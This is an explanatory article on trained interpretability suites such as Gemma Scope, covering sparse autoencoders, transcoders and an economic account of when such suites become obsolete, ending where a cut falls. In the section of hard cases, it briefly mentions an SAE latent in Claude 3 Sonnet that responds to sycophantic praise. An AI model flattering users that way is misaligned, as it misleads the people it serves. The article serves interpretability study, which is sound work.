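# How trained interpretability suites lose value when the decomposition method changes

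## Trained interpretability suites and what they are made of

A trained interpretability suite is a released collection of small neural networks that split a language model's internal activity into parts a person can read, together with the labels, evaluation results and tools that make the networks usable. Each network is called a *dictionary*, and the parts it produces are its *latents*. Suites are used in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, one of the best-known suites, in July 2024 for its open Gemma 2 language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, also lists Llama Scope, which covers the model Llama-3.1-8B.

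Such collections are released mostly because training them is expensive. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Gemma Scope*, the technical report on the Google DeepMind suite, that the cost of training a comprehensive set of dictionaries keeps most researchers outside industry from training one, and that a shared set would let them start from finished dictionaries.

### Activations and the residual stream

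A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer in turn then transforms these vectors. The numbers at any intermediate point are the model's activations.

In a transformer, the architecture behind today's chat assistants, every token position carries one running vector through all the layers. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. Each layer has two components that compute something from it and add the result back. The attention module moves information between token positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately: it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to every number that comes out, and multiplies by a second matrix. With normalisation steps left out, Barez and colleagues write layer $\ell$ as

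$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The residual stream after any layer therefore equals the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all the attention modules and MLPs up to that point. The natural places to inspect a layer are the attention output, the MLP output, and the residual stream. These are the *sites* where people train dictionaries.

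### Why single neurons are hard to read

The most obvious part to examine is the neuron, one of the numbers inside the MLP to which the nonlinear function is applied. Some neurons stand for a single concept, as early researchers in the field hoped all of them would, but many respond to several apparently unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats and programming-language tokens. Such neurons are called *polysemantic*. An observer who sees a high value on one of them cannot tell from that value which of its meanings is present.

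The leading explanation is *superposition*, the idea that a network represents more features (properties of the input) than it has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated it in small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained a network to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions, and varied the features' sparsity, or how often each one was absent. When all the features were usually present, the network represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

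This packing causes what Elhage and colleagues call interference. Because the directions are not perpendicular, one active feature looks like a faint activation of its neighbours. Sparsity limits the interference, because two features that rarely occur together rarely disturb each other, and the nonlinear function can filter out small amounts of noise. High-dimensional spaces also have far more room than a plane. A space of $n$ dimensions holds only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. If a model uses that room, most feature directions will not line up with any neuron, and each neuron will respond to many features.

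Superposition is less certain in large language models than in toy models. Barez and colleagues call it a hypothesis, not an established fact, and cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for every feature. Dictionaries can also find readable latents where there is no superposition, so finding such latents does not prove that superposition is present.

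### The sparse autoencoder

Suppose that features are directions and that only a few are active at a time. Then it should be possible to find the directions by training a second, much simpler network on the model's activations. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the standard attempt. It takes an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ of $n$ numbers, turns it into a list of $M$ latent values, most of them zero, and tries to rebuild $\mathbf{x}$ from that list. In the notation of Lieberum and colleagues, the encoder and decoder are

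$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(\mathbf{W}_{\mathrm{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{W}_{\mathrm{dec}}\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

Each of the $M$ columns of $\mathbf{W}_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the direction that belongs to one latent, and $M$ is much larger than $n$. The reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is a weighted sum of those directions plus a constant. Training minimises

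$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})\|_0.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, in which $\|\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})\|_0$ counts the nonzero latents and $\lambda$ sets how much each one adds to the loss. The dictionary's *L0* is the average of that count over many activations, so an L0 of 50 means about fifty latents are active on a typical token.

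Earlier SAEs penalized the sum of the latents' sizes (L1) instead, because a plain count gives gradient descent no slope to follow. But the L1 penalty pushes every latent value towards zero, even when the latent is plainly present. The Gemma Scope dictionaries avoid this with an activation function called JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own learned threshold. Values above the threshold pass unchanged, and values below it become zero. Training uses an approximate gradient for the thresholds to get around the missing slope.

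A case with very small numbers shows the mechanics. Let activations have two numbers and let the SAE have three latents, with directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, each of length one. The encoder uses the same three directions, the constants are zero, and every threshold is 1.8. Now take the activation $\mathbf{x} = (1.3, 1.5)$:

1. The encoder multiplies $\mathbf{x}$ with each direction and gets 1.3, 1.5 and $0.6 \times 1.3 + 0.8 \times 1.5 = 1.98$.
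2. Only 1.98 exceeds the threshold, so $\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = (0, 0, 1.98)$ and one latent is active.
3. The decoder returns $1.98 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (1.188, 1.584)$.
4. The error is $(0.112, -0.084)$, and its square is 0.0196.

Without thresholds all three latents would be active, and the decoder would return $(2.488, 3.084)$, about twice the right answer, because the directions overlap.

With different thresholds, the same activation could be split so that the first two latents are active at 1.3 and 1.5 and the third is inactive. The reconstruction would then be perfect, but two latents would be active instead of one. If $\lambda$ is 0.05, the one-latent version has a loss of 0.0696 and the two-latent version 0.1, so training favours one latent. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, the losses are 0.0296 and 0.02, so training favours two. The parts the dictionary finds in the same activation therefore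 depend partly on the training rule.

Unlike a *linear probe*, an older tool that needs much less compute, an SAE is trained without a researcher choosing which concepts it should find. A linear probe is a linear classifier that a researcher trains on a model's raw activations, using labelled examples, to predict one chosen property, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative. High accuracy shows that the property can be read from the activations, but not that the model uses it.

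### The first Gemma Scope

Most earlier SAE work on larger models covered a single layer, often in a proprietary model. Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs at all three sites of every layer in two sizes of Gemma 2, and at selected layers of other models. The number in a model's name is its approximate parameter count in billions. A "base" model is trained only to predict text, while an "instruction-tuned" model has had further training to answer users.

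| Gemma 2 model | Latents per SAE, every layer and all three sites | Latents per SAE, selected layers of the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| 2B base, 26 layers | 16K and 66K | 33K to 1M |
| 9B base, 42 layers | 16K and 131K | 33K to 1M |
| 27B base, 46 layers | none | 131K |
| 9B instruction-tuned, 42 layers | none | 16K and 131K |

The complete grids alone contain 408 dictionaries (26 layers plus 42 layers, each at three sites and two widths), hence the usual description of "more than 400". The team released several versions with different L0 for each combination of layer, site and width, which brings the total to more than 2,000. Together, the dictionaries in the main release have more than 30 million latents, although many of them probably overlap.

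Nearly all of the dictionaries are JumpReLU SAEs. Some of those in the right-hand column form a series trained at the same place in the model, each twice as wide as the last, so that researchers could study *feature splitting*, in which one latent in a narrow dictionary splits into several more specialised latents in a wider one. The release also included one set of transcoders for the 2B base model. Transcoders are dictionaries that predict an MLP's output from its input.

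Each SAE was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens of text. Lieberum and colleagues estimate that training the suite took over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The release announcement, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024), gives the figure as about 15% of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B. By either measure, this is a lot of compute for a set of research instruments, and it produced dictionaries for only one model family.

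### What comes with the weights

A newly trained dictionary is several large matrices. Latent 4,112, for example, has a direction and a threshold, but no one can yet say what it means. Much of a suite's usefulness comes from the work that people and programs do on top of the matrices.

**Labels and dashboards.** To find out what a latent represents, researchers look for what the passages that activate it most have in common. Google DeepMind's announcement shows one latent that is active on "hot" in "hot cakes" and on "socks" in "knock their socks off", and the team concluded that it has to do with idioms. Nobody can do this by hand for 30 million latents, so a language model usually writes the labels. To test a label, researchers have a language model use it to predict where the latent will be active, then correlate the predictions with the real values. JumpReLU SAEs were about as interpretable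 as two competing SAE designs in tests of this kind on Gemma 2 9B and in ratings by human judges. Visitors to Neuronpedia's online demo, *Gemma Scope* (2024), can browse latents and their labels, and can steer the model, which means changing its output by turning a latent up or down.

Lieberum and colleagues saved about 20 pebibytes of Gemma 2 activations to disk. Eight billion tokens at one site in one layer of the 9B model take up about 100 tebibytes. The team calculated that storing the data for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than running the model again to regenerate it. They also wanted to retrain dictionaries with different sparsity settings, and they note that generating activations on the fly would have looked better if they had known the exact settings in advance. The stored activations depend on the model, the text and the site, but not on the loss function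 of the dictionary later trained on them.

Lieberum and colleagues published each SAE's L0, *delta loss* and fraction of variance unexplained. Delta loss is how much worse the language model predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation. The fraction of variance unexplained compares the reconstruction error with the error from always guessing the average activation. These two measures can diverge. SAEs on the residual stream had a consistently higher delta loss than those on attention or MLP outputs, while their unexplained variance was roughly comparable. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that even a small error in the residual stream does real damage because later layers receive everything through it. They add that the field had no agreed measure of a good SAE.

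Training the suite required software to collect activations, load them from disk fast enough (over a gibibyte per second for a single SAE on the 9B model), and split large dictionaries across chips. Google DeepMind open-sourced one piece of this software, Mishax, a library the team used to adapt its existing code to the new Gemma models. It also released a tutorial with the weights.

Other researchers use a suite and publish findings in terms of its latents. For example, Kantamneni and colleagues found a single SAE latent that tracked grammatical acceptability more accurately than the official labels in CoLA, a data set of sentences labelled as acceptable or not (cited in Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*). A result like this refers to one latent in one dictionary, so anyone who trains a new SAE has to search for its counterpart, which may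 not exist. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers repeat SAE training on the same data with a different random seed, often fewer than half of the latents stay the same, and rare and context-specific latents vary most.

### One model, one method

A dictionary fits the activations of the model that produced its training data. An encoder built for vectors of length $n$ cannot accept vectors of another length, and even vectors of the same length may use different coordinates. Elhage and colleagues point out that one can multiply all of a model's word vectors by an invertible matrix and the weights that follow by its inverse. The model's outputs stay the same, but every coordinate of its word vectors is different. The residual stream allows the same kind of rearrangement, so the directions an SAE learned from the original model would be wrong for the altered copy. There is also no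 reason to expect two models from separate training runs to share coordinates.

Within one model, a dictionary is also specific to the layer and site it was trained on. An SAE trained on the MLP output of layer 12 learns only what that MLP adds to the residual stream, which is a small fraction of the total. The dictionary depends on its training text too. Sharkey and colleagues cite a finding that SAEs trained on general pretraining text mostly lack good latents for a model's refusal of harmful requests, whereas SAEs trained on chat-formatted text have them.

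Each generation of the suite is tied to one generation of Gemma models. Google's *Gemma Scope* page directs people studying Gemma 3 to a newer suite, Gemma Scope 2, and Google keeps the original available for people still working with Gemma 2.

The tie to the method is easier to overlook, because dictionaries of different kinds can look alike on disk. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) gives the equations for an SAE and a basic transcoder, and the encoder and decoder have the same form in both. The SAE's loss compares its output with its input vector, while the transcoder's loss compares its output with the MLP's output for that vector. Transcoder latents are therefore parts of a computation, rather than parts of an activation as SAE latents are. A researcher with a full set of SAEs for a model who decides to study its computations through transcoders needs new dictionaries,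 even if the model's weights have not changed.

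## What counts as a suite becoming obsolete

The numbers in a dictionary's matrices stay the same after release, so if a suite loses value, something around it has changed. Economists call this kind of loss obsolescence. Ahmad, Aspden and Schreyer (2005) define it in *Obsolescence and Depreciation* as the process by which a capital good goes out of use, becomes dated or earns less, for reasons other than wear and tear and catastrophes.

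A suite is *obsolete* for a task when an available alternative is worth more for that task, after accounting for the resources needed to obtain and use it. The definition names a task because people use the same dictionaries for different jobs, such as detecting a known concept or searching for concepts nobody had thought of, and a suite can be useless for one job but the best available for another. Earnings can't show what a suite is still worth, as they usually can for a factory machine, because laboratories give suites away.

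Let $v_s$ be what a researcher's results are worth when she does the task with the suite, and $c_s$ what she still has to spend to use it, in compute and working time. An alternative $a$ has the same two quantities, $v_a$ and $c_a$, and also $k_a$, the cost of getting it, which includes training, labelling and learning how it works. The suite is obsolete for her task when, for some alternative,

$$v_a - c_a - k_a > v_s - c_s.$$

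She always has the alternative of dropping the task, which makes all three quantities zero. A suite is therefore obsolete if its results don't justify the effort of using it, even if nobody has anything better.

The cost of training the suite does not appear in the formula, because nobody can get that money back. *Principles of Engineering Economic Analysis*, a textbook, calls such a cost *sunk* and warns against counting it in replacement decisions. In a worked example from Penn State's course page *General Replacement Philosophy*, a new machine costs $500,000 and saves $240,000 a year in operating costs for four years. After tax, and with a required return of 18% a year, buying it comes out about $30,000 ahead of keeping the old machine. The calculation does not include the price of the old machine.

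### Why a better method is not enough

Old and new equipment often run side by side in the same industry. The economist Wilfred Salter explained why in 1960, according to Harcourt, in *The Systemic Downside of Flexible Labour Market Regimes*. Owners keep an old machine as long as it covers its running costs, but they buy a new one only if they expect it to cover its full cost and earn a normal profit. A trained suite has the same advantage over a better method whose dictionaries nobody has trained yet, because the suite's training is already paid for.

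Suppose each team that uses the old suite gets results worth $100,000 and spends $20,000 on using it, for a net gain of $80,000. A new kind of dictionary would give results worth $160,000 for the same running cost, for a net gain of $140,000, but training a full set would cost $400,000. Several teams could share one set.

| Teams | Total if they keep the old suite | Total if they train the new one |
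|---|---|---|
| 5 | 400 | 300 |
| 6 | 480 | 440 |
| 7 | 560 | 580 |

Five teams do better with the old suite. If they owned no suite, and training either kind cost 400, they would gain nothing from the old method and 300 from the new one, so they would choose the new one. A method can therefore be superseded, because nobody starting afresh would choose it, while a suite already made with it is still worth using. With seven teams, training the new suite is worthwhile if they can agree to split the cost. If a company trains the new suite and gives it away, each team's only cost is learning to use it. If that cost is 10, the new suite is worth 130 to each team, and the old one is obsolete for this task.

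A suite becomes obsolete sooner when training takes less compute. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to reduce that compute, the Layer Group SAE, which groups layers with similar activations and trains one dictionary per group instead of one per layer.

Old equipment can also go out of use because the labour needed to run it becomes more expensive. Diewert (2008), in *The Aggregation of Capital over Vintages*, quotes a 1966 model by Solow, Tobin, von Weizsäcker and Yaari in which technical progress raises wages until running an old machine costs more than its output is worth. Similarly, a suite can go out of use once researchers have more productive ways to spend their time, even if its dictionaries work exactly as before.

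### Four kinds of loss

**The suite no longer applies.** The developer withdraws the model, or researchers need to study a different one. This lowers $v_s$ by an amount that depends on how much of the dictionary carries over to the new model.

**Something outperforms it.** The suite does the task as well as it ever did, but an alternative now does it better or with fewer resources. ESCWA's *Obsolescence*, a United Nations glossary entry taken from a 2001 OECD manual, defines obsolescence only in this sense: an asset loses value because a "newly introduced asset of the same class" is more productive, more efficient or more suitable. That definition is too narrow for interpretability suites, since an existing tool of a different kind may outperform a dictionary.

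**People stop believing the claims that justified a suite.** Many researchers hoped that SAEs would find the basic units in which a model computes. An SAE's latents depend on the data used to train it, which Sharkey and colleagues call undesirable given that hope. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) rejects the hope outright. Researchers also question how much of a model an SAE captures. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers inserted the reconstructions of a 16-million-latent SAE into GPT-4, which then predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

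A researcher who accepts these criticisms will lower her estimate of $v_s$ for any task that needs a complete account of how the model reaches an answer. She may leave it unchanged for a task such as finding a direction that steers the model, because she can check directly whether the latent steers it.

**Nobody maintains the tools and hosting.** This raises $c_s$. If the website hosting a suite's labels and dashboards closed, a user would have to run the model over a large body of text and write the labels again. Software that loads the dictionaries can stop working when the libraries it depends on change. Diewert's paper also models machines that need more maintenance each year, and the software is the only part of a suite that ages this way. This loss is often the easiest to reverse, because one interested person can repair the software.

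### Three kinds of method change

Researchers can revise a method, change what it decomposes, or stop using trained dictionaries for the task. These changes reduce an existing suite's value by very different amounts.

#### Revisions within one method

New SAE variants have appeared in quick succession since late 2023. All of them rebuild an activation vector from a few latents, and they differ mainly in the rule that determines which latents are active.

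| Variant | What it does | Reason for it |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Sets negative values to zero and penalises the sum of the rest | The starting point |
| Gated | Decides separately whether a latent is active and how strongly | The penalty no longer shrinks latents that are really present |
| TopK | Keeps the $k$ largest latents for each token | The researcher chooses the L0 directly |
| BatchTopK | Keeps the $k \times B$ largest latents over a batch of $B$ tokens | Some tokens can have more active latents than others |
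| JumpReLU | Gives each latent a learned threshold | Weak activations drop out and strong ones keep their size |
| Matryoshka | Trains nested portions of the dictionary, each to rebuild the activation alone | General concepts are less likely to break up into narrow ones |

*AbsTopK* (2025) gives a mathematical reason to treat several of these as one method. It proves that ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK each solve a problem of the same form, which is to stay close to the encoder's raw values while minimizing a penalty on nonzero latents, and that they differ only in the penalty. The revisions can also be combined. *Mind the Tail* (2026), a paper on an image model, trains ReLU, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs with the Matryoshka objective. Its results also illustrate why researchers wanted TopK. Two ReLU SAEs whose penalties differed by a factor of ten had about 7 and 151 active latents on average, whereas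 TopK SAEs set to 16 and 32 active latents had exactly that many.

A later variant is not always better. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) points out that JumpReLU's sparsity can't be set in advance, so reaching a chosen L0 takes a lot of trial and error. But *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) compares JumpReLU SAEs with the later BatchTopK SAEs on one layer of Gemma 2 2B, measuring how well a probe restricted to a few latents could predict labelled properties. The two did about equally well at low L0, and JumpReLU did much better at high L0.

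The case for Matryoshka SAEs also depends on which tests are used. In a wide SAE, a latent for words that begin with a certain letter may stay inactive on some of those words because more specific latents respond to them instead, which researchers call *absorption*. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports that absorption gets worse as dictionaries get wider in every architecture in the benchmark SAEBench except Matryoshka. But the survey adds that this improvement concerns first-letter properties, and that tests on board-game models, where researchers know the right answer, do not distinguish Matryoshka from the other designs. New variants are still appearing, including one that *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) compares with ReLU and TopK.

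Whether a revision devalues an existing suite depends partly on whether users can apply it to dictionaries they already have. Solow wrote in 1960, in a passage that Diewert quotes, that some progress consists of using existing equipment better, but most innovations have to be built into new equipment. SAE revisions include both kinds. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that one can replace an SAE's activation function after training. Training a ReLU SAE with a weak penalty and using TopK or JumpReLU on it afterwards was sometimes more efficient than training with a stronger penalty. But with SAEs trained by TopK, JumpReLU did worse than TopK when more latents were active than during training. The Matryoshka objective shapes the directions, so anyone who wants its benefits has to train new dictionaries.

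Even then, the tests, the software and the procedure for writing labels need little change from one SAE design to the next, which keeps $k_a$ low. The labels have to be rewritten because the new dictionaries have different latents. A lower $k_a$ makes it easier for a new SAE suite to replace an old one, but the tools that people built around the old suite remain usable afterwards.

#### A change in what is decomposed

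Sharkey and colleagues object that SAEs decompose activations, which are only the inputs and outputs of a model's mechanisms. They say that describing the mechanisms themselves takes further analysis, which can be laborious and expensive. Transcoders, which decompose an MLP's computation, are a response to this problem.

Sharkey and colleagues classify both SAEs and transcoders as *sparse dictionary learning*. Their different training targets matter more to a suite's value than this shared classification, because changing an SAE's activation function cannot turn it into a transcoder.

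A few designs are borderline. The *end-to-end SAE*, which Shu and colleagues describe, is trained to minimize the difference between the language model's predictions with and without the SAE in place, rather than the reconstruction error. It still splits one activation at one site into latents, so it counts as a revision, although its latents may differ considerably from an ordinary SAE's.

#### Departure from trained dictionaries

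Researchers may also stop using dictionaries for a task. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish between splitting a network into parts to ask what each one does and starting with a concept to look for the part that corresponds to it. Dictionaries are used for the first approach and linear probes for the second. A researcher who switches from a dictionary to a probe needs none of the suite's latents or labels, though she may reuse its stored activations and test data. She also needs no replacement suite, so $k_a$ covers little more than some labelled examples and a few minutes of compute.

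### The counterfactual test

Laboratories often change the model and the method together. Gemma Scope 2 covers Gemma 3 instead of Gemma 2, and it offers transcoders as well as SAEs. A team that stopped using the first Gemma Scope when the second came out may have wanted the newer model, the newer kind of dictionary, or both, and we cannot tell which from the date of the switch.

One can separate the causes by asking what the team would have done if only one thing had changed. In the first case, the team keeps its model, and dictionaries made by the new method become available for it. In the second, the team moves to the new model, and the old method is still the only one. The method change is responsible if the suite becomes obsolete only in the first case, and the model change is responsible if it does so only in the second. If the suite becomes obsolete in both cases, either change would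 have been enough, and blaming only one is arbitrary. The suite might also become obsolete only when both change, for example if the new method is worth adopting only on a model that the team would otherwise have ignored.

The choice of task can determine, before anyone examines the evidence, whether new models or new methods do more to make suites obsolete. If the task is to audit the newest Gemma model, dictionaries for an older one start at a severe disadvantage, even if methods stay the same. If the task is to learn how language models in general handle grammar, researchers can keep using an old model for years, so a new method is more likely to be what makes their suite obsolete. Researchers comparing the two kinds of change should therefore specify which tasks they mean.

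Some experiments come close to the first half of the test. *Jumping Ahead* (2024), the paper that introduced JumpReLU SAEs, compared them with Gated and TopK SAEs on Gemma 2 9B, using about 131,000 latents for each SAE and the same three sites after the same three layers. Because the model, sites and width were held constant, differences in the results come from the SAE design and its training. The second half would require training the same design on two models and checking how useful the old model's dictionaries remain on the new one. Such experiments supply only the $v$ terms, so someone still has to work out what a replacement costs and who would pay for it.

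### Three hard cases

Anthropic trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a closed model, in 2024. Shu and colleagues mention a latent from that work that responds to sycophantic praise. Anthropic retired the model on July 21, 2025, according to its *Model deprecations*. This model change made the SAEs obsolete for monitoring a model in public use.

Whether the SAE is still useful for studying Claude 3 Sonnet itself depends on access to the model's weights. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, so its own researchers could still run the SAE. Outsiders never had the weights, so they could not compute the activations even before the model's retirement. They could, however, test published claims against the model's behaviour until then. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*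 lists limits on research among the downsides of retiring models.

**A GPT-2 SAE in a classroom.** GPT-2 is a small open model that OpenAI released in 2019, and Shu and colleagues list it among the first models to which researchers applied SAEs. A course might use one of these SAEs to show students what a latent is. Newer models are far more capable, and newer SAE designs reconstruct activations better, but the students need a model that runs on a laptop and latents they can understand in an hour. If the teacher has already written exercises around particular latents, moving to a newer suite would take her several days for little gain. The SAE is still good for teaching, even though it is useless for finding out how a current frontier model works. It would become obsolete for teaching if the software stopped working and repairing it took longer than rebuilding the course around something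 else.

In 2025, Google DeepMind reported a case in which a linear probe outperformed an SAE. The model stays the same and the tool changes, so this counts as a method change under the counterfactual test, specifically a move away from trained dictionaries. It counts even though the probe is the older tool, because the definition is based on the alternatives' worth, not their age. A probe for one concept takes so little compute to train that the suite lacks the protection it has against a new kind of dictionary.

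It is less clear that the suite *became* obsolete. If a probe would have outperformed it on the day it came out, the suite was never the best tool for that task, and people only learned this later, when someone ran the comparison. The loss is then partly a drop in how valuable people believed the suite to be. The result also applies only to tasks where someone can name the concept and collect labelled examples. A probe cannot look for a concept that nobody has thought to label, so the suite may still be the better tool for finding such concepts.

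## From sparse autoencoders to transcoders

To explain how a language model reaches an answer, researchers look for a *circuit*, a small set of the model's parts that together produce one behaviour. They have to trace how earlier parts affect later ones, often through several MLPs. Transcoders make this easier because each one is a wider, sparser network that stands in for an MLP and has latents a person can read.

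In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) trace transcoders to proposals from 2023 and 2024. They credit the first rigorous evaluation to Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, who argued for using transcoders to find circuits in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024).

### The equations side by side

Let $\mathbf{x}$ be the vector that enters an MLP at one token, and $\mathbf{y} = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{x})$ the vector that the MLP adds to the residual stream. An SAE on the MLP's output, a transcoder and a *skip transcoder* all try to produce $\mathbf{y}$:

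$$\text{SAE:}\quad \hat{\mathbf{y}} = \mathbf{W}_{\mathrm{dec}}\,\sigma(\mathbf{W}_{\mathrm{enc}}\mathbf{y} + \mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{enc}}) + \mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

$$\text{Transcoder:}\quad \hat{\mathbf{y}} = \mathbf{W}_{\mathrm{dec}}\,\sigma(\mathbf{W}_{\mathrm{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{enc}}) + \mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

$$\text{Skip transcoder:}\quad \hat{\mathbf{y}} = \mathbf{W}_{\mathrm{dec}}\,\sigma(\mathbf{W}_{\mathrm{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{enc}}) + \mathbf{W}_{\mathrm{skip}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

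Training minimises $\|\mathbf{y} - \hat{\mathbf{y}}\|_2^2$ in each case, while keeping most latents at zero. The SAE and transcoder equations differ only in the encoder's input, which is the decoder's target vector for an SAE and the MLP's input for a transcoder.

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose introduced the skip transcoder because sparsity limits how well a plain transcoder can imitate an MLP. If 32 latents are active, the transcoder's output responds to small changes in $\mathbf{x}$ along at most 32 directions, while an ordinary MLP usually responds along many more. The skip transcoder adds a linear map from input to output, $\mathbf{W}_{\mathrm{skip}}$, so the latents only have to account for the rest. But whatever passes through this matrix bypasses the latents, so their labels do not cover it. Paulo and colleagues left interpreting the matrix to future work.

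### Following an effect through an MLP

Suppose a researcher has SAEs on both sides of an MLP and wants to know how strongly an early latent $i$ affects a later latent $j$. When latent $i$ has the value $z_i$, it contributes $z_i\mathbf{d}_i$ to $\mathbf{x}$, where $\mathbf{d}_i$ is its decoder direction. Latent $j$ multiplies the MLP's output by its encoder vector $\mathbf{e}_j$. With normalisation left out, a small change in $z_i$ changes the input of latent $j$ at the rate

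$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_i}\,\mathbf{e}_j^\top \mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{e}_j^\top\, \mathbf{J}(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i, \qquad \mathbf{J}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{W}_{\mathrm{out}}\,\mathrm{diag}\big(\phi'(\mathbf{W}_{\mathrm{in}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{in}})\big)\,\mathbf{W}_{\mathrm{in}}.$$

$\mathbf{J}(\mathbf{x})$ is the MLP's *Jacobian*, the matrix of derivatives of each output with respect to each input, and $\phi$ is the MLP's nonlinear function. The vectors $\mathbf{e}_j$ and $\mathbf{d}_i$ are fixed, but $\mathbf{J}(\mathbf{x})$ changes with the input because each neuron's derivative depends on how far it is from its threshold.

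A one-unit MLP shows the difficulty. Its unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1)$, which is $x - 1$ when $x$ is above 1 and zero otherwise. The early latent sets $x$ directly, and the later latent reads the output directly.

1. At $x = 0.5$ the output is 0 and the derivative is 0. Raising $x$ to 0.6 changes nothing, so the early latent appears to have no effect on the later one.
2. At $x = 2$ the output is 1 and the derivative is 1. Raising $x$ to 2.1 raises the output to 1.1, so the two latents appear to be strongly connected.
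3. If half of all tokens have $x = 0.5$ and half have $x = 2$, the average derivative is 0.5, which is wrong for every token.
4. The derivative can mislead even at a single input. At $x = 2$ it suggests that removing the early latent would lower the output by $1 \times 2 = 2$, but the output only falls from 1 to 0.

A real MLP has thousands of such units, and an SAE latent typically combines many of them. According to Dunefsky and colleagues, a researcher must then either include all the neurons, which makes the circuit too large to understand, or take derivatives at a particular input, which mixes up the model's general behavior with its behavior on that input.

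With transcoders, the link between latents takes a simpler form. Let latent $i$ now belong to the transcoder of one layer and latent $j$ to the transcoder of a later layer. Latent $i$ adds $z_i\mathbf{d}_i$ to the residual stream, and latent $j$ reads the stream with its encoder vector. The direct contribution of $i$ to the input of $j$ is

$$z_i\,(\mathbf{e}_j \cdot \mathbf{d}_i).$$

Only $z_i$ depends on the prompt. The dot product depends only on the two dictionaries, so a researcher can calculate it once for all inputs without running the language model.

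The single-unit MLP becomes a transcoder latent with an encoder weight of 1, a constant of −1 and a decoder weight of 1. If an earlier latent writes to $x$ with weight 1 and a later latent reads the result with weight 3, the two links have strengths $1 \times 1 = 1$ and $1 \times 3 = 3$, whatever the input. At $x = 0.5$ the middle latent receives $0.5 - 1 = -0.5$, stays inactive and contributes nothing to the later latent. At $x = 2$ it receives 1, activates and contributes 3. The threshold still matters, but it now belongs to one labelled latent, and anyone can check whether that latent is active.

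This formula covers only the direct path, and a contribution matters only if latent $j$ is active. An effect can also travel through attention to another token, or through the transcoders of the layers in between, and each route needs its own calculation. Normalisation also rescales the stream before each MLP by an amount that depends on the token. The skip matrix is easier to handle because an effect that passes through it has strength $\mathbf{e}_j^\top\mathbf{W}_{\mathrm{skip}}\mathbf{d}_i$, which is also the same for every input.

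SAEs on the residual stream also have some fixed links. If one SAE describes the stream before an MLP and another describes it after, part of an earlier feature's effect on a later one bypasses the MLP, and the strength of that part is a fixed dot product. But the part that goes through the MLP still depends on $\mathbf{J}(\mathbf{x})$.

A transcoder circuit is only as accurate as the transcoder's imitation of the MLP. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) tests this imitation in six of Google DeepMind's transcoders for Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. It measures how closely each transcoder's Jacobian agrees with the real MLP's. In late layers, cosine similarity was 0.1 to 0.2 lower for all six transcoders than for the MLP's own neurons. Most of the agreement came from transcoder latents that closely matched individual neurons. On this measure, a researcher may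 do better with the neurons, which need no dictionary training but are usually harder to interpret.

Transcoders have superseded SAEs for studying circuits that run through MLPs, because they break the MLP's computation into readable pieces and SAEs do not. For example, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses existing transcoders from Hanna and colleagues, each with 163,840 latents, to look for circuits in the Qwen-3 models. When transcoders are already available for a model, a researcher studying circuits has little reason to start with SAEs.

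### Why a trained SAE cannot become a transcoder

A team that already has SAEs trained on MLP outputs can't avoid paying for new training by simply loading them as transcoders. Software could load such an SAE without an error, because an MLP's input and output vectors have the same length, but the results would be meaningless.

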